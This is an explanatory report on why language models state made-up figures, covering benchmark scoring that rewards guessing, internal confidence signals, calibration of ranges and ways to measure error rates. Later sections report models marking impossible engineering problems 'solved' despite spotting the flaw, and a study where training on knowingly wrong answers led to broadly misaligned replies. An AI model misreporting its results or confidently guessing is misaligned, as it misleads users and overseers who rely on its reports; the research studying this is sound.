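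Post-training could teach a model to decline questions it would probably get wrong. Kalai and colleagues think the usual scoring method discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that is 30% sure of a coverage rate then averages 0.3 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so it should guess, and the same holds at 1% confidence. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of scoring, whatever the model's beliefs about the right answer.

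A penalty for errors changes the decision. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error costs *L* points and the model's chance of being right is *c*, then a guess earns on average

*c* − (1 − *c*)*L*

With *c* = 0.3 and *L* = 3, that is 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so abstaining is better. Guessing pays only if *c* > (1 − *c*)*L*, which rearranges to *c* > *L*/(1 + *L*). The threshold *t* is therefore *L*/(1 + *L*), and a test designer who wants a particular threshold can set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). (The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

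The choice of penalty for wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a public set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The last two columns of the table show these results rescored as points per 100 questions.

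| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed to answer | Average value of a guess at 30% confidence | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 0.3 | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | above 50% | −0.4 | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | above 75% | −1.8 | −201 | −56 |
| 9 | above 90% | −6.0 | −651 | −212 |

o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher than the newer model's, but it made almost three times as many errors. If the penalty for each error is more than about 0.04 points, the newer model scores higher. With a penalty of a full point, however, the newer model's score is negative, so it would have done better to decline every question.

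Accuracy-only scoring was the norm when the preprint appeared. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests, including GPQA (science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. A reply that leaves out a doubtful detail or asks the user for a missing measurement also gets no credit on a test that checks only for the right answer. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because if the search fails to find a sealant's data sheet, a guess still scores at least as well as admitting that the data sheet wasn't found.

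Test scores are not part of training, so the argument depends on developers choosing and adjusting their models to do well on the tests. The rewards used in training can also directly favour guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models, which grade replies during post-training, inherit people's preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones.

The evidence that rewarding guesses causes hallucination is weaker than the proofs about pretraining. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues blame both a lack of knowledge and a reward for guessing, but don't separate the two experimentally. Tong and colleagues provide some direct support. The Qwen3 models they studied handled missing information much worse after training that rewarded only correct results. But gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on half of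 its questions while accuracy-only tests were still the norm, so those tests evidently don't force developers to build models that always guess.

### What happens when the prompt states the scoring rule

Several national exams deduct marks for wrong answers, and candidates are told so in advance. Kalai and colleagues propose the same for tests of models. The prompt would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than, say, 75% confident, because an error loses 3 points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. They call a test with such instructions an open rubric, and one that presents only the question a closed rubric.

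It helps to state the error penalty in the prompt because no single level of caution suits every penalty. A model that abstains below 60% confidence is too cautious if errors lose no points and too bold if each one loses 9. With the penalty stated, one model can do best at every level by adjusting how often it answers, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. A tester can check for this by comparing the model's correct answers and errors at different thresholds, without asking it for a percentage. Stating the penalty can only work as well as the model's estimate of its own chance of being right, and for quantities that estimate is often too high.

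The team tested the idea on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. According to *Reproducing the experiments*, the instructions published with the code, the models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The penalties were 0, 1, 3 and 9. With the closed rubric, each model saw only the question, so the researchers collected one set of answers and rescored it at each penalty. With the open rubric, the prompt included the rule, so they ran the models again for each penalty.

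They also tried a simple way of reducing hallucinations. The model answered each question twice and checked whether the answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and if not, it replied "I don't know". This catches a coverage rate that changes between attempts, but not a wrong rate that the model repeats every time.

Horokh and Rizzo report that when the models were not told the scoring rule, having them check their answers made them abstain more and hallucinate less, but also lowered their accuracy. A developer who adopted this method would therefore have fallen in an accuracy ranking. When the models were told the rule, all four abstained more, and the versions that checked their answers had higher net scores than those that didn't. To score above zero, a model needs more than three correct answers for every error if the penalty is 3, and more than nine if it is 9.

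Horokh and Rizzo summarize the closed-rubric result as a loss in net score for the versions that checked their answers. That can only be true when the penalty for errors is small or zero. If two answers to the same question disagree, at most one is right, so the first is right no more than half the time on average. Once the penalty for an error is a full point, replacing such answers with "I don't know" can't lower the expected score, whether or not the prompt mentions the penalty. The closed rubric instead affects the model's behaviour, since a model that hasn't been told about a penalty has no reason to be more careful.

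The experiment shows that current models can respond to a stated penalty, and that accuracy scores hide the benefit of a method that reduces errors. It doesn't show that developers would train better models if they changed their tests, because it involved no retraining. SimpleQA also consists of trivia questions with one short answer each, and the models had to answer from memory, whereas someone asking about sealant may be using an assistant that can search.

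### How well the assumptions fit practical advice

The proof's conclusion is conservative because relaxing any of three simplifying assumptions would probably raise the error rate. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors, but real text contains many, including data sheets that contradict themselves about the yield of a bag. They also assume that each fact can be written in only one way and that the test questions resemble the training questions.

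The argument assumes that facts are arbitrary, which makes it look stronger for supplies than it is. One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, but sealants of similar thickness cover similar areas, and the yield of a bag of concrete follows from its weight and density. A model that has learned typical values will therefore usually get closer to the true figure than a random guess would. Its answer may still count as an error under the theorem, which treats rates of 5.1 and 50 square metres as equally wrong if the rate on the label is 5.0.

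The theory doesn't cover questions with missing details. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Their definition of an error depends only on the question and the answer, so it can't account for what the user meant. Similarly, if a user forgets to mention a slab's depth, the theory doesn't cover an answer of "60 bags" that silently assumes 5 cm. The scoring argument still helps explain why models fill in the missing detail instead of asking for it.

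### Is hallucination unavoidable?

Kalai and Santosh Vempala titled an earlier paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and other researchers have argued that hallucination is inevitable in any language model. Kalai and colleagues disagree, and limit the claim to models that have had only pretraining. Their counterexample is a system with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers. It can answer questions on the list, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and do calculations such as 3 + 8, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. In a talk on this work, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

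This is consistent with Theorem 1, which implies that a model that makes no errors must have a large *δ*, so it can't match the probabilities of its training text. Post-training can break that match. A model that declines whenever it is unsure has a large *δ* but may still be well calibrated in the everyday sense, because the answers it does give are as reliable as they sound.

The counterexample shows that a model can avoid hallucinating, but nobody would use an assistant that could answer only the questions on a list. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work which found that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Developers of assistants that give practical advice must therefore choose how many correct figures to give up in exchange for fewer wrong ones.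 An assistant that refused to estimate paint coverage would make no errors about it, but people would have to check the label for a number that the assistant could often have supplied.

### Have developers changed their scoring?

Some prominent tests now penalize errors. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a factual test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, adds points for correct answers, deducts as many for errors and doesn't penalize refusals. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 of the company's overall ranking added AA-Omniscience and dropped three older tests, including MMLU-Pro, one of the nine that gave no credit for abstaining.

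The leading model on AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2, has a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, which implies that it answers about 12% of the questions wrong. If each error subtracted 3 points instead of 1, the model would score about 43 points per 100 questions. If each error subtracted 9 points, it would score about −29.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of errors among all the questions that a model didn't answer correctly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a rate of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. Two versions of its successor, Gemini 4, now have a rate of 4%. Artificial Analysis has since removed the easiest questions from the test, but that probably doesn't explain so large a drop. More likely, Google trained the newer models to abstain. A model can have a low rate without knowing much.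 The next lowest, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which is too small to have stored many facts. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, but its accuracy and net score imply a rate of more than 50%, so it still guesses wrongly on most of the questions it can't answer.

Developers also report scores that penalize errors. Horokh and Rizzo note that Anthropic used a net score in 2026 that gave 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0 for an abstention. Reporting this score hasn't made each new model more cautious. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. It gave more correct answers but also made more errors, and its net score was slightly lower. With a penalty of 1, a model raises its expected score by guessing whenever it is more than 50% sure, so extra guesses that are right about half the time barely change the score.

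These changes concern how developers and testers report results. Outsiders can't see which rewards developers use in training, and a published net score is only indirect evidence of those rewards.

### What an error costs

A threshold of 50% may be fine for a quiz but is too low for a medicine dose. Horokh and Rizzo record Kalai's comparison of two questions that a model might get wrong. One is what "PGGB" stands for, and Claude Sonnet 4 suggested names such as "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which does not exist. The other is how much an elevator can carry, where a wrong answer could get someone hurt.

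The harm from a wrong answer depends on the setting as well as the subject. In another of the lecture's examples, a wrong birthday is usually harmless, but it could be harmful in a hospital that needs the date to confirm a patient's treatment. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm. They consider this impractical for a general test, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the people using it. They would settle for openly stated thresholds, even if these are somewhat arbitrary.

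A single penalty also ignores the direction of an error. If an elevator can safely carry eight people, an answer of six means a few extra trips, while an answer of twelve could lead to an overloaded car. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, one that is too low loses 1, and one that is too high loses 9, and the model is 80% sure of its figure. If any error would be on the low side, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 points on average, and the model should answer. If any error would be on the high side, the average is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0, and the model should decline or give a deliberately low figure. When ordering concrete, a low estimate is the worse error, so estimators round up.

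## Can a model tell that its figure is a guess?

A penalty for wrong answers can make a model more careful only if the model's internal state differs between figures it has learned and figures it is making up. That difference also has to match the model's errors, and the answer has to express the doubt to the reader. Any of these conditions can fail on its own. For example, a model might have an internal signal of doubt about a sealant's coverage and still write "5 square metres per litre" with no qualification.

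*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty from confidence. Uncertainty is how widely the model's possible answers are spread. Confidence is the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, and someone with the right label can check the answer. A model that would write "5 square metres" every time has little uncertainty, even if the figure on the label is 8.

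### Signals inside the model

As a model processes each token, it computes lists of numbers, called hidden states, that it uses to predict the next token. In 2025, *Do I Know This Entity?* reported patterns in these numbers that differ between athletes or films the model can recall facts about and ones it can't. When the researchers changed these patterns, they could make a model refuse to answer questions about names it knew, or invent details about names it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

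At least some assistants seem to decline to answer by default, and recognising a name switches this default off. This can fail because a model can recognise a name without having learned the fact in question. For example, the name of a famous washing machine brand could switch off the refusal even if the model has never learned the part number of the drain pump.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, looked for a similar signal in twelve models. The questions were about 1,200 Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, plus 240 invented ones. A probe, a small program trained to find patterns in a model's hidden states, examined those states at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer. The probe could separate real names from invented ones in all four model families.

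Only one of the twelve models, Gemma-4-12B, declined questions without special prompting. When Brzezinka weakened its familiarity signal, its refusals on well-known names rose from 24% to 100%. Strengthening the signal cut refusals on unknown names from 73% to zero. Qwen3-14B also had a signal that separated invented names from real ones, but it answered confidently regardless. Even for the most popular tenth of the real names, only 16% of its answers were correct.

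Familiarity is a limited guide to accuracy. In an earlier study by Brzezinka, a similar signal separated well-known names from invented ones almost perfectly but was much worse at predicting whether the answer would be right. In the newer study, methods that examined the finished answer predicted errors better on average than the familiarity signal did.

Other hidden states do carry information about whether a particular answer is right. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a probe trained to pick out correct answers. The probe mostly detected a difference between right and wrong answers, rather than refusals. A Llama model had refused 63% of one set of questions, but removing those refusals reduced the probe's advantage over the best prediction from the question's wording only from 25 percentage points to 21.

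*Hallucinations Undermine Trust* (2026) is more pessimistic. It notes that probes trained on one kind of question often work poorly on others, and that models make some factual errors with high internal confidence. It concludes that the information needed to separate right from wrong is often missing inside the model. This seems plausible for questions about supplies. A model that learned a wrong yield from a manufacturer's inconsistent data sheet may not show the internal uncertainty expected of one choosing among fifty equally likely coverage rates.

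For quantities, a probe can also recover the spread of a model's possible answers. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama-2-7B sequences of numbers to continue and sampled 100 continuations of each. Their probes used only the model's hidden states from before it had written a digit, and predicted the order of magnitude of the next number more than 90% of the time. The probes also closely tracked the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the sampled answers. So the hidden states contain something like a range, although the model normally writes a single number. But the range describes what the model might write, and the true value can lie outside it. Llama-2-7B is also an old model, and continuing a sequence is different from recalling the yield of a bag.

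### Three ways to measure confidence

Most people who use a commercial model can't inspect its hidden states, so they have to estimate its confidence from what it produces.

One method uses the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in its answer. If it gives "8" a probability of 0.9 after "coverage in square metres per litre:", it is more confident in that figure than if the probability were 0.3. The probability of an answer several tokens long is the product of the probabilities at each step. But an answer's total probability is split among its different wordings. Liang and colleagues give the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which a program must recognise as the same amount before it can add their probabilities. Some companies also don't make enough of these probabilities available.

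Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage is easier and works in any chat window. But the model generates the percentage as text too, and it may have little connection with the probabilities that produced the original figure.

The remaining method is to ask the same question several times and check how often the answers agree. Like the two-answer check on SimpleQA, this misses a wrong figure that the model repeats every time. In an illustrative example from Liang and colleagues, a very small Qwen model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to a maths question, although its hidden state resembled those associated with uncertainty. Rewording the question between attempts helps with some errors, but the errors that Kim and colleagues call confabulations persist however the question is worded.

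Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, compared all three methods on multiple-choice science questions. They sorted answers into ten confidence bands and measured calibration error as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each band. GPT-4o answered 95% of high-school biology questions correctly, and the calibration error of its stated confidence was about 3 percentage points. On expert-level chemistry it answered 35% correctly, and the error rose to 48.5 points because its stated confidence fell far less than its accuracy.

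Llama-3-70B got roughly 30% of the expert chemistry questions right. Its calibration error was 51 points for stated confidence, 29 for token probability and 59 for repeated sampling. The poor sampling result is weak evidence about how well agreement between answers works alone, because the method used only three samples and also used the confidence stated in each.

Xu and colleagues got better results by asking for confidence separately from the answers. The model read ten questions and estimated how many it could get right, then answered them in response to a separate prompt. GPT-4o's calibration error on expert chemistry fell from 48.5 points to 16, but on some easy subjects the method made calibration worse. A bigger drawback for practical advice is that an estimate of six correct answers out of ten does not identify the four wrong ones.

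Those models date from 2024, but more capable models haven't fully solved the problem. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) covers 15 models and 200 questions. Two models had better-calibrated stated confidence than the human tester, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than an open model with 32 billion parameters on the same 300 questions, but its stated confidence had a calibration error of about 25 points, roughly twice that of the smaller model. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), estimates based on the probabilities of different meanings were more accurate than the percentages the models printed. When token probabilities are available, they are usually more reliable than the model's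 stated confidence.

### How often ranges contain the true value

When a model estimates a quantity, its confidence in one exact number isn't very informative. It may give a 20% chance that a job needs exactly 120 bags, but a chance close to 100% that it needs between 110 and 130. Researchers therefore ask for a range with a stated chance of containing the true value.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on FermiEval, a set of rough estimation questions from Science Olympiad contests, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models gave ranges that were meant to contain the correct answer 99% of the time, but did so only about 65% of the time. The correct answers were powers of ten, so a miss generally meant an error in the order of magnitude.

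Asking for more certainty made almost no difference. GPT-4o-mini's 90%, 95% and 99% ranges contained the answer 63%, 59% and 64% of the time. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the model considers only some of the values it should, a theory they call the perception tunnel. If those values hold a share *β* of the total probability, a range meant to contain the answer with probability *p* will contain it with probability *βp*. With *β* = 0.65, the three ranges would contain the answer 59%, 62% and 64% of the time. That is fairly close to the results, but it doesn't show that the model works this way.

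When Epstein and colleagues instead built the ranges from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities, the ranges contained the answer 85%, 89% and 90% of the time. The probabilities therefore reflected much more doubt than the ranges the model wrote.

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested larger models on 1,000 forecasts, such as the size of the 2025 shortfall in silver supply. The models could search a collection of earlier news articles before giving a 90% range. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 79.1% of its ranges containing the true value, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 came last with 61.5%. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company.

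The ranges were still informative, because all the models tended to give wider ranges when their estimates were less accurate. They also did better with small numbers. Most exceeded 80% when the true value was between 1 and 10, but fell below 65% when it was over 100,000. This is mildly encouraging because household quantities are usually small, but forecasting an uncertain future is a different task from recalling a figure printed on a label.

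Results for existing facts are worse. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to estimate 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs, and to give each a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. The average was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, 20.0% for GPT-5.2 and 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning produced wider ranges, but they didn't consistently contain the true value more often.

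The wording of the questions may explain part of this. One example asks for a percentage of Germans and "a 95% confidence interval", which a model could interpret as the sampling error of a large survey. That range would be much narrower than one reflecting the model's own uncertainty about the figure. Some estimates were also far from the true values. On the American health questions, the typical estimate was 18% when the typical true value was 40%, so modestly widening the range would not have been enough.

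Other tests had similar results. In *CausalDS* (2026), which tested models on data analysis, every model's 95% ranges contained the true value less than 95% of the time. *OpenEstimate* (2025) found that six leading models' estimates, taken with their stated uncertainty, were about as informative as five random observations of the quantity. None of these tests covered quantities such as bags of concrete or tins of paint, so they don't establish how often a model's range for one would contain the true value, but they give good reason to assume that the range will be too narrow.

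A developer can correct for this with a method called conformal prediction. Suppose a model estimates paint coverage at 10 square metres per litre, with a range of 9 to 11. The developer asks the model many similar questions with known answers and measures each error as a multiple of the width of the model's range. If about 95% of the errors are no larger than 1.5 widths, the corrected range is 10 ± 3, or 7 to 13. Hobor and colleagues found that a correction of this kind brought most ranges close to the intended 95%. The guarantee applies only if new questions resemble the old ones, and someone asking about a single tin of paint has no set of old questions.

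### Why a range is more useful to a buyer

If a model's answer is "120 bags", the buyer can't tell whether 120 is the most likely amount needed, the middle of the possible amounts or a cautious upper estimate. The best amount to buy depends on how likely each possible amount is and on how much it would cost to buy too many or too few.

Suppose the ground under a slab is uneven, and the job is equally likely to need any number of bags from 100 to 140. Each leftover bag wastes 5 dollars. Each missing bag costs 20 dollars, because the buyer has to make another trip while the first batch sets. The table shows the average cost of three choices.

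| Bags bought | Average cost of leftovers | Average cost of running short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 (middle estimate) | $25 | $100 | $125 |
| 132 (80th percentile) | $64 | $16 | $80 |
| 140 (maximum) | $100 | $0 | $100 |

The best amount is the one that has an 80% chance of being enough. To see why, consider whether to add one more bag to an order of *q* bags. Let *F* be the chance that *q* bags are already enough, *s* the cost of being one bag short and *e* the cost of one extra bag. The added bag saves *s* with probability 1 − *F* and wastes *e* with probability *F*, so it is worth buying as long as

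(1 − *F*)*s* > *Fe*, or *F* < *s*/(*s* + *e*)

If running short costs four times as much as a surplus, the limit is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. If the two cost the same, the buyer should choose the middle estimate. If a shortage costs nine times as much, the 90th percentile is best, or 136 bags in this example. A single number from a model therefore can't suit both someone who lives next door to the shop and someone an hour away, because they should buy different amounts for identical slabs.

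Piskorz and colleagues train their probes on the same principle. To find a percentile *τ*, they penalize an estimate *q* of a value *y* by the larger of *τ*(*y* − *q*) and (1 − *τ*)(*q* − *y*). With *τ* = 0.8, the penalty is 0.8 for each unit the estimate is too low and 0.2 for each unit it is too high, again a ratio of four to one.

An overconfident range makes the 80th percentile look lower than it is. Suppose the model offers 114 to 126 bags as a 90% range when the real possibilities run from 100 to 140. That range would contain the right amount only 30% of the time, which is well within what Hobor and colleagues observed. A buyer who assumes that all amounts in the range are equally likely would put the 80th percentile at 124 bags. Buying 124 leaves the buyer short 40% of the time instead of 20%, at an average cost of 100 dollars. That is still better than buying 120, so even a poor range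 can help if the buyer uses its upper part.

### Noticing a problem but reporting it as solved

A model may not express the uncertainty reflected in its internal signals. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a small language model trained on classical Chinese whose internal signals could have guided it to express uncertainty but never did. When the training text contained phrases of doubt, the model learned them as a writing style and did not connect them with its own uncertainty, so post-training has to create that connection.

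An experiment on engineering problems shows that a model can also express doubt in the text of an answer but leave it out of the final result. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid version and one made physically impossible by changing a single value or assumption. Two independent methods of solving each problem had to agree to within one part in a million. The models had to mark every problem "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not warn them that some might be flawed. A reply counted as a rejection if the model chose "cannot solve" or withheld a required answer.

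In one pair, a heavily loaded beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down, so its left end lifts by 3.49 mm. The impossible version includes a gauge reading showing that end moved down by 2.84 mm. GPT-6-Astra pointed out the contradiction and answered "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but ignored the gauge, calculated the forces for a lifted beam and marked the problem "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the end had stayed down. Claude Haiku 4.5 used the false reading in its calculation without checking it.

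Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected seven, Sonnet 5 three and Haiku 4.5 two. Skill at solving valid problems explained only part of the difference. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, GPT-5.5 solved 16 and Opus 4.8 solved 19, yet GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the impossible problems, compared with seven for Opus 4.8. Most models rarely rejected a valid problem. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, which rejected 14 valid problems and 10 impossible ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

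Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of the 90 impossible problems they received, although all 12 replies stated the flaw. In 11 of them, the model solved a corrected version of the problem but still reported the original as "solved". Ignoring a gauge that must be wrong is reasonable, and an engineer who read the whole reply would see the correction, but a program that read only the status would miss it. In five of these cases, the correction appeared only in the prose, not in the part of the reply meant for software. A shopping app would create the same problem if it extracted "60 bags" from an answer and dropped the sentence about an assumed depth of 5 cm.

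The older Opus 4.8 made a more serious kind of error. It stated the flaw in eight of its 23 misses, but in five of those eight it still gave numbers for the impossible situation, such as the stress left in a beam after a load that would have collapsed it.

Yang and Wang then retested four of Anthropic's models with both the original prompt and a version that replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason.

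| Model | Impossible problems rejected | With "flawed" option | Valid problems solved | With "flawed" option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The rise in rejections was statistically significant for every model except Sonnet 5.5, which had little room to improve. But three of the four models solved fewer valid problems. The number of pairs in which the model got both versions right rose from 12 to 30 for Opus 5 and from 8 to 19 for Opus 4.8, but fell from 26 to 25 for Sonnet 5.5. The new format both changed the label and asked for an explanation, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The format may have prompted some models to check the problem as well as report what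 they found.

Opus 5's results also varied between runs. With the original prompt, it had rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in three earlier runs, but only 12 in the retest. Yang and Wang couldn't determine whether Anthropic had changed the model or the model was inconsistent. The sample is small, and eight of the 12 misses by the three recent models came from the beam-and-gauge family. AI raters, not engineers, judged whether a reply had stated the flaw.

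### Guesses and knowingly wrong answers

Making up a coverage rate for lack of a better figure is a different fault from having the right figure and writing another, even if the two answers look identical. *HACK* (2025) calls a hallucination "dishonest" when the answer conflicts with the model's internal knowledge. The word suggests an intention to deceive, which such a conflict doesn't establish.

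Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, deliberately produced such conflicts. Some of their training questions, generated from recipes, covered scaled ingredients, unit conversions, substitutions, cooking times and yields. They instructed a model to make a believable slip, such as using the conversion factor for a neighbouring unit, and to state the resulting quantity, time or temperature in one confident sentence. They then trained Qwen3.6-27B on the questions and wrong answers without the instructions, sorted into five levels of wrongness.

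The trained model gave similarly wrong answers to new questions. But when choosing between the true answer and five wrong ones, its probabilities still favoured the true one. Training had changed what the model wrote without erasing the correct information. A probe for truthfulness gave a less clear result. After the model was trained on more extreme errors, its hidden states for those errors became harder to distinguish from those for true answers. The two measurements support different conclusions about what the model "believes", so the word needs care.

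The more strongly the original model had disbelieved the answers in its training data, the more often the trained model also gave harmful or otherwise misaligned replies to unrelated questions. This held for cooking, sports rules, trivia and maths. In maths, the share of misaligned replies rose from 4% with mildly wrong training answers to more than 60% with the most extreme ones.

The way a false fact is taught also matters. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught models 12 false facts about news events in two ways. In one, the training examples came from a model simply told to assert the false version. In the other, they came from a model given a coherent account of a world in which it was true. With the coherent account, the hidden states of most of the trained models favoured the false version over the true one, which is closer to an honest mistake. The coherent account also led to fewer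 misaligned replies for 11 of the 12 facts.

The multiple-choice test suggests a way to classify a wrong figure. Suppose a model gives the yield of a 20 kg bag as 0.012 cubic metres when the figure on the label is 0.009. A researcher could offer the model several yields and compare the probabilities it assigns to them. Nearly equal probabilities would suggest a guess, while a strong preference for 0.012 would suggest a false memory. A preference for 0.009 would show that the model could recognise the right figure, but not that it had retrieved that figure when it wrote 0.012. People, too, often recognise a name on a list after failing to recall it.

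Developers don't normally train assistants to give wrong quantities, so a wrong yield in an ordinary chat is much more likely to be a guess or a false memory than a knowingly wrong answer. Training a model to admit misconduct would therefore not be enough, because a model that has mistaken 0.012 for the true yield has no misconduct to admit. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* cites an experiment in which models learned to confess to intentional safety violations, but this did not carry over to hallucinations.

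## How can the rate of wrong specifics be measured?

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of chances to make one, and an evaluator has to decide what counts as each. Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions about supply amounts, and the model declines to answer 15. Of the 85 figures it gives, 50 are within 2% of the reference answer, which the evaluator treats as correct. Another 14 are off by 2% to 10%, 12 by 10% to 25%, and 9 by more than 25%. Of the 21 figures off by more than 10%, 13 are too low. Six of the 21 come with a warning that the figure is uncertain. The evaluator could truthfully report any of the rates in the table.

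| What counts as an error | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2% off, out of all questions | 35 ÷ 100 | 35% |
| More than 10% off, out of all questions | 21 ÷ 100 | 21% |
| More than 25% off, out of all questions | 9 ÷ 100 | 9% |
| More than 10% off, out of the questions answered | 21 ÷ 85 | 25% |
| More than 10% off, or declined | 36 ÷ 100 | 36% |
| More than 10% off, out of the questions not answered correctly | 21 ÷ 36 | 58% |
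| More than 10% off and given without a warning | 15 ÷ 100 | 15% |
| More than 10% too low | 13 ÷ 100 | 13% |

### Choosing the questions

A model's error rate depends heavily on the subject. When Chang and colleagues tested models on how-to instructions, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote usable instructions for 60% of the tasks about education and jobs, 42% of those about cooking and 27% of those about electronics. The same model would have scored higher on a test with more cooking tasks and fewer electronics tasks.

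Evaluators also tend to remove questions that most models answer correctly, because those questions don't help rank the models. Artificial Analysis did this for version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, and most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. A model's error rate on a test filtered this way is probably much higher than its error rate on ordinary questions.

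Publishing the questions lets other researchers check them, which Norman and colleagues consider essential, but it also lets developers train on them. Such training doesn't seem to have distorted AA-Omniscience scores so far. Artificial Analysis publishes only some of the benchmark's questions, and 86 models' scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points. Chang and colleagues tested the effect of memorization directly by training two models on the web pages behind some of their questions, up to ten times per page. The smaller model's score rose by at most 3.3 points and the larger one's by at most 6.1.

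### Grading a value, a claim or a whole procedure

Suppose a recipe contains ten numbers and the model has a 5% chance of getting each one wrong, independently. An evaluator who grades each number separately will report an error rate of 5%, while one who grades whole recipes will find at least one wrong number in about 40% of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Grading every claim in the answer usually gives a lower rate than either. If the recipe contains 40 claims, including "wash your hands" and "serve warm", and only the oven temperature is wrong, the error rate is 2.5%. A model can lower this rate by adding obvious advice, without getting any more temperatures right.

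Grading the values in an answer is the most direct way to measure wrong specifics, but it misses figures that the answer should have included but didn't. Grading the whole procedure can catch these omissions, but a verdict of "failed" doesn't identify the fault. Measuring how often a model gives a wrong temperature therefore requires grading the values as well.

### Who writes the reference answer?

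The manufacturer's data sheet is the obvious reference for the yield of a bag of concrete, but it can be inconsistent. One of the sheets discussed earlier implies 96 bags for a slab by one row and 120 for the same slab by another. A model that answers 96 is exactly right by the first row and 20% too low by the second, so the evaluator has to settle the conflict before grading.

For some questions, an expert needs to write both the question and the answer. Norman and colleagues prepared 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnosis. A political consultant helped write the voting questions and their answers. The researchers wrote the medical questions from public material, and a physician then supplied plausible diagnoses. They concluded that error rates aren't valid unless experts are involved in the early stages. One of their questions describes joint pain, morning stiffness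 and swollen fingers, and asks whether the patient has psoriatic arthritis. A doctor would normally want to examine the patient before answering, so any yes-or-no reference answer would be doubtful.

A model can also write the questions and answers from trusted documents, which takes less human work. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated agent that produced 6,000 questions this way, with people only reviewing the results. The answers are no better than the documents and the agent's reading of them.

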